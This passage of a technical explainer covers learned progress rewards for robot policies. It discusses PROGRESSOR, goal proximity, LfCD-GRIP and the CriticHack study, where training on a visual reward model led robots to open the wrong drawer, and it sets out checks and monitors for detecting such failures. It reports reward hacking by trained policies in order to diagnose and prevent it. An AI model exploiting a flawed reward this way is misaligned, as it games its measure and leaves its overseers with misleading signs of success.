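In PROGRESSOR, Ayalew and colleagues continue to train the progress network on demonstrations while the policy practises, but add frames from the policy's recent attempts, so they don't need a separate classifier. The target for the added frames is 0.9 times the network's current prediction. In a state that appears only during practice, a mistaken score of 0.8 falls to about 0.28 after ten full corrections. A state that also appears in demonstrations keeps most of its score, because its demonstration label pulls the prediction back up. If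 the two kinds of frame have equal weight and the network minimises squared error, a label of 0.8 leads to a stable score of about 0.73.

These corrections improved PROGRESSOR's results on several simulated tasks, especially opening a door and hammering. A competing method, TCN, trained only on demonstrations and failed at every task, which Ayalew and colleagues attribute to the difference between the demonstrations and the states that the policy reached. That can't be the whole explanation, because PROGRESSOR without its corrections also trained only on demonstrations and still did well on two tasks.

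*Generalizable Imitation Learning from Observation via Inferring Goal Proximity* (Lee, Szot and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter version. It labels each demonstrated state with a goal proximity of δ^(T−t), where T − t is the number of steps left and δ is 0.95, so the label is 0.36 with 20 steps left and 1 at the goal. Every state from the policy's own attempts gets a target of 0. The reward for a step is the change in predicted proximity minus a penalty for uncertainty, which is the standard deviation of five trained networks' predictions for the new state.

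The next table shows how much each part contributed, averaged over four simulated tasks. Each figure is the increase in success over GAIfO-s, which uses a classifier like Rank2Reward's but no progress score.

| Reward | Without uncertainty penalty | With uncertainty penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only (GAIfO-s) | – | 18.4% |
| Proximity at every step | 25.8% | 26.4% |
| Change in proximity | 66.7% | 68.7% |

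Lee and colleagues describe the uncertainty penalty as especially important for the proximity score, but it added only 2 points to the better version. The choice between rewarding proximity and rewarding its change mattered far more. This agrees with the earlier calculation that rewarding proximity itself at every step encourages hovering, although doing so worked better on two of the paper's tasks, a walking robot and a robot hand.

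### The cost of penalising anything new

All these guards treat a difference from the demonstrations as evidence of a mistake, which becomes less reasonable as the policy improves. When a policy trained with PROGRESSOR learned to reach a target, its success peaked a tenth of the way through training, and then its return declined. The decline was smaller without the corrections. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that the method was penalising behaviour that already resembled the expert's, and suggest adjusting the factor of 0.9 during training.

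Goal proximity has the same problem in a stronger form, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, because successful attempts also get targets of 0. If a state appears equally often in demonstrations and practice, the best prediction is half its demonstrated label. Halving every score would leave the order of familiar states unchanged, so the policy can still learn the demonstrated route. In a navigation task, the method succeeded almost every time when the demonstrations covered only a quarter of the starting and goal positions. A route better than the demonstrated one is harder to learn, because its states may have no demonstrated label to offset the zeros.

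*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested a learner that can make moves its demonstrator can't. The demonstrator crosses a grid along the top row and down the right-hand column because the controls allow only horizontal and vertical moves. The learner can also move diagonally. Learners trained with goal proximity and the other comparison methods stayed on the demonstrated route.

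An invented 10-by-10 grid shows how a shorter route can earn less than the demonstrated one. The demonstrated route takes 18 steps and the diagonal takes nine. Suppose that the discount factor γ is 0.99, that the demonstrated states keep their labels, and that the states in the middle of the diagonal score 0. If the reward is the change in proximity, the demonstrated route returns about 0.55 and the diagonal about 0.53. On the diagonal, the policy loses its starting proximity immediately, while the reward at the goal comes later and is discounted.

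The paper's method, LfCD-GRIP, assigns target scores to states in the learner's own attempts. It runs the proximity network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the predictions vary. A state counts as reliable if its predictions vary less than those for the least certain demonstrated state. Between two reliable states in the same attempt, the method raises the target smoothly with each step. States that don't lie between two reliable ones keep a target of 0. On the invented grid, the higher targets raise the diagonal's return to about 0.58, making the shortcut the better choice.

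LfCD-GRIP was the only method to find the diagonal. In a larger maze where the demonstrator could only accelerate gently, it needed 100 steps on average, compared with 113 for goal proximity. On a real robot arm, it picked up and placed an object in 12 seconds, while a policy that copied the demonstrations took 100 seconds. The demonstrator was slow mostly because the joystick moved one axis at a time, so this task favours methods that depart from the demonstrations.

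The method also reintroduces the temporal-order assumption, so if the robot pauses between two reliable states, the target keeps rising during the pause. The engineer has to accept either some of this false credit or a policy that stays close to the demonstrations. Staying close is safer for tasks that people can already demonstrate well.

### CriticHack: opening the wrong drawer

A guard against unfamiliar states may not help when a wrong action looks almost the same as the right one. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, studied this kind of superficial progress by telling a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further. The simulator measures both distances directly,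 but the reward models don't receive these measurements.

The initial policy came from supervised training on drawer demonstrations, with no learned reward. In the main experiment, each training run consisted of 40 rounds of 126 attempts, and the reward was Robometer's estimate, from eight video frames, of the probability that the task had succeeded. The control runs used the same starting policy, task and training procedure, but the reward was the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened.

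The table shows the changes after training, in percentage points, measured on 512 test attempts per policy. Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1 per cent. The last column also counts successful attempts in which the robot opened the upper drawer.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures | Upper drawer opened |
|---|---|---|---|
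| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Simulator's measurement | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

Training with Robometer increased wrong-object failures by 9.2 points more than the control did, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 13 points. All five Robometer runs showed the increase, and so did three more runs on a second machine. Only the reward differed between Robometer and the control, so the task, the starting policy and the learning algorithm can't explain the difference. An engineer who recorded only successes would miss these failures and conclude that the training had worked.

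Robometer's published recipe rewards the robot for predicted progress, subtracts a penalty for each step, and ends the episode when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, the estimate exceeded that threshold in 89 per cent of wrong-object failures but only 73 per cent of real successes. The recipe therefore often ended the episode, and with it the step penalties, when the wrong drawer was open.

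The experiments show that training on a learned visual reward can make superficial progress more common, but they don't show that time labels caused the mistake. The main runs optimised a success probability, and time labels were only part of Robometer's training. The runs with the published recipe are more relevant because they reward progress, but they use the same model and its faulty success test.

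The behaviour also carried over to a real robot. Luo and colleagues tested policies from three training runs per reward on a physical copy of the cabinet, without further training. Each row covers 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the simulator's measurement | 20.0% | 10.0% |

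### Why successes and failures rise together

Robometer's accuracy looked good because most of the initial policy's failures were easy to recognise. On the initial attempts, its AUROC was 0.850 for telling successes from all failures, but 0.539, barely above chance, for telling successes from wrong-object failures. For the other kinds of failure, such as not opening any drawer, which made up 352 of the 424 failures, it was 0.914.

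When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to "open the top drawer", Robometer still gave higher average scores to attempts that had opened the middle one. When they changed it to "pick up the cup", every group of attempts that had opened a drawer scored close to 0. The score therefore depended on the type of action but hardly on which drawer the robot opened. RRM-Bench-1K found a similar weakness with objects in the wrong place.

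Luo and colleagues explain the results with a rule that comes from a common training objective, which maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the initial policy. A larger β keeps the new policy closer to the initial one. Under the best policy for this objective, the probability of each attempt is its initial probability times exp(r/β), where r is the attempt's reward, rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

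The next table applies this to the drawer task with β = 0.5, treating each attempt as if it earned the average score for its outcome. The average for other failures follows from the overall average of 0.32.

| Outcome | Initial share | Average score | Multiplier before rescaling | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 29.7% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23.0% |
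| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47.3% |

Successes score higher than wrong-object failures, but both score far above the overall average, so both become more common and other failures become less common. When optimisation is weak, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is higher than that of the attempts training can replace with it. On the drawer task, training can replace any attempt with a wrong-object failure, so the comparison is with the average over all attempts.

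A separate study started from a different initial policy and compared outcomes in the same test situations before and after training. Across five Robometer runs, 302 failures that didn't involve the wrong object became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures.

Reweighting the initial attempts is only an approximation, because a policy can also learn actions it never tried before. Luo and colleagues used the actual scores to calculate a rise of 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, while the average rise over all eight Robometer runs was 10.2 points.

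Stronger optimisation can make the result worse if wrong-object failures receive the highest scores. In a more restricted experiment, the learner could choose only among 24 fixed sequences of random noise that determined the robot's actions. In one run, the average Robometer score rose from 0.30 to 0.79 while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

A second task tested the rule's predictions before training. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a block while another cube stood nearby. The initial policy tended to choose a cube by its position, so the main alternative to stacking the wrong cube was stacking the right one. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes from one of the two positions, even when the colours were nearly the same.

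Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong stacks would increase if the wrong cube stood in the favoured position, and they rose from 20 to 69 per cent of attempts. When the two cubes changed places, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose to 88 per cent. Wrong stacks also disappeared in a third arrangement, as predicted. A reward model can therefore work well in one arrangement of a scene and fail badly in another, which is a strong reason to test it on the exact set-up where the robot will practise.

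### Checking the initial policy and changing the reward

The rule leads to a check that an engineer can run before training:

1. Run the initial policy, for example for 120 to 512 attempts.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, using the simulator or by watching the videos.
3. Calculate the reward that each attempt would earn.
4. Compare the average for wrong-object failures with the average for the attempts they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

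The check was correct in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues applied it, and they made seven of those predictions before training. It takes far less work than a training run of 5,040 attempts. On the real robot's videos, wrong-object failures averaged a score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all attempts, so the check would have flagged the problem there too.

The same comparison should work for stalling and looping if the engineer labels them separately and sums the reward over each episode. A final score isn't enough, since the policy may collect reward gradually while hovering. The check can't cover mistakes that the initial policy never makes, so the engineer should repeat it during training, when new mistakes may have appeared.

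If the check fails, training for a shorter time is a poor remedy. In the study with the other initial policy, Robometer had raised wrong-object failures by 0.7 points after 10 rounds and by 3.8 after 40. Stopping early would have limited this increase but also prevented most of the improvement in success.

Luo and colleagues instead change the images that Robometer scores. After each simulated attempt, they copy the final states of the scene, return every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and render the frames again. An open upper drawer then looks as it did at the start, so the robot gets no credit for opening it. On the drawer task, the average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61.

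Training on the new images raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about as much as the simulator's own measurement did. On the real robot, the resulting policies had wrong-object failures in 10.8 per cent of trials. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19 to 82 per cent. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back didn't help. Cancelling the reward whenever another object moved didn't help either, because successful attempts on the drawer task also nudge the other drawers.

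The repair needs no outcome labels, but training requires a simulator that can reset each object separately. The repair also hides damage to the objects it resets. If the robot opens the right drawer but knocks over a vase, the new images show the vase standing, so discouraging that damage requires a separate penalty.

Another option is to train a small classifier on measured outcomes, as Luo and colleagues did for the drawer task with 384 labelled attempts. Starting from the other initial policy, a reward based on this classifier alone raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying that reward by Robometer's score gave almost the same result, 15.5 points, so Robometer added nothing useful. But both rewards came only at the end of an attempt, and a progress score might still help by guiding the robot during the attempt. For a single task with measurable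 success, labelling a few hundred attempts seems more worthwhile than developing an elaborate correction to a general-purpose reward model.

### Signs to watch during training

The most useful check is to compare the learned score with an independently measured outcome. If the score climbs while success stays level or falls, the policy is probably exploiting an error, as in the run where the score more than doubled and successes fell from 12 to 4. But the main CriticHack runs would have passed this check because success rose too, so the engineer has to count wrong outcomes separately.

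Watching the highest-scoring attempts is an easy way to find outcomes that need counting. Luo and colleagues used Robometer's score to rank 20,992 attempts from the study with the other initial policy, and 13 of the top 16 were wrong-object failures, compared with about three expected in a random sample of 16.

In a task that ends on success, episodes should become shorter as the policy improves. If they become longer while the total reward rises, the policy may be stalling or looping to collect more reward. This pattern should appear in cases like Robo-Dopamine's policies without shaping, which stopped in "good-enough" states. Shorter episodes can be misleading if dropping an object or falsely declaring success also ends the attempt. Li, Jain and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting every failed attempt at the maximum length, so failing quickly can't improve the average.

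An engineer has to look at progress within an episode to tell stalling from looping. *Causal-History Test-Time Scaling for Failure Recovery in Autoregressive World-Action Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for policies that have finished training. In one example, a robot misses the handle of a microwave, keeps pulling as if it had grasped it, and ends up moving back and forth near the closed door.

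Their system, FARE, uses a frozen progress model to estimate a change p between −1 and 1 after each short sequence of actions. It adds these changes to an accumulated progress P as follows:

- If p is positive or zero, the new progress is P + (1 − P)p.
- If p is negative, the new progress is P + Pp.

FARE then counts the consecutive updates in which p stays at or below a small threshold and, separately, those in which P fails to exceed its earlier peak by more than that threshold. If either count gets too high, FARE may intervene, but it waits while the arm and gripper are both moving substantially, since an interruption could spoil a grasp.

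Suppose accumulated progress, P, is 0.5 and the estimated changes alternate between +0.2 and −0.2. P then goes to 0.60, 0.48, 0.58 and 0.47. Every positive change resets the count of updates without progress, so that count stays low. But P doesn't exceed 0.60 again, so the count of updates since the last peak keeps growing. A robot that stands still raises both counts, if the progress model doesn't score waiting as progress.

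The same counts could be useful during training, although Li, Chen and colleagues tested them only on fully trained policies. An engineer could record the share of episodes in which each count passes its limit and check whether that share grows. The limits should be longer than any wait or retreat that the task requires. Neither count would detect the robot that opens the wrong drawer, because its score reaches new peaks as it would in a successful attempt.

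| Sign | Likely failure | When the sign can be absent |
|---|---|---|
| Many steps without progress, with longer episodes | stalling | the score rises while the robot waits |
| Some steps show progress, but the score reaches no new peak | looping | the score ends each cycle slightly higher |
| The score rises while measured success is level or falling | superficial progress, or false high scores in unfamiliar states | successes increase as well |
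| Wrong outcomes become more common | superficial progress | nobody has defined or labelled the wrong outcome |
| Success peaks early and then falls, with a guard that lowers practice scores | the guard penalises good behaviour | the policy never finds the better behaviour |

These comparisons need many attempts. A rise in wrong-object failures from 14 to 25 per cent equals twice its standard error only with about 100 attempts before training and another 100 afterwards. In an early test on the real robot, wrong-object failures rose from 22.5 to 37.5 per cent after Robometer training, but 40 trials per policy were too few to distinguish that rise from chance.
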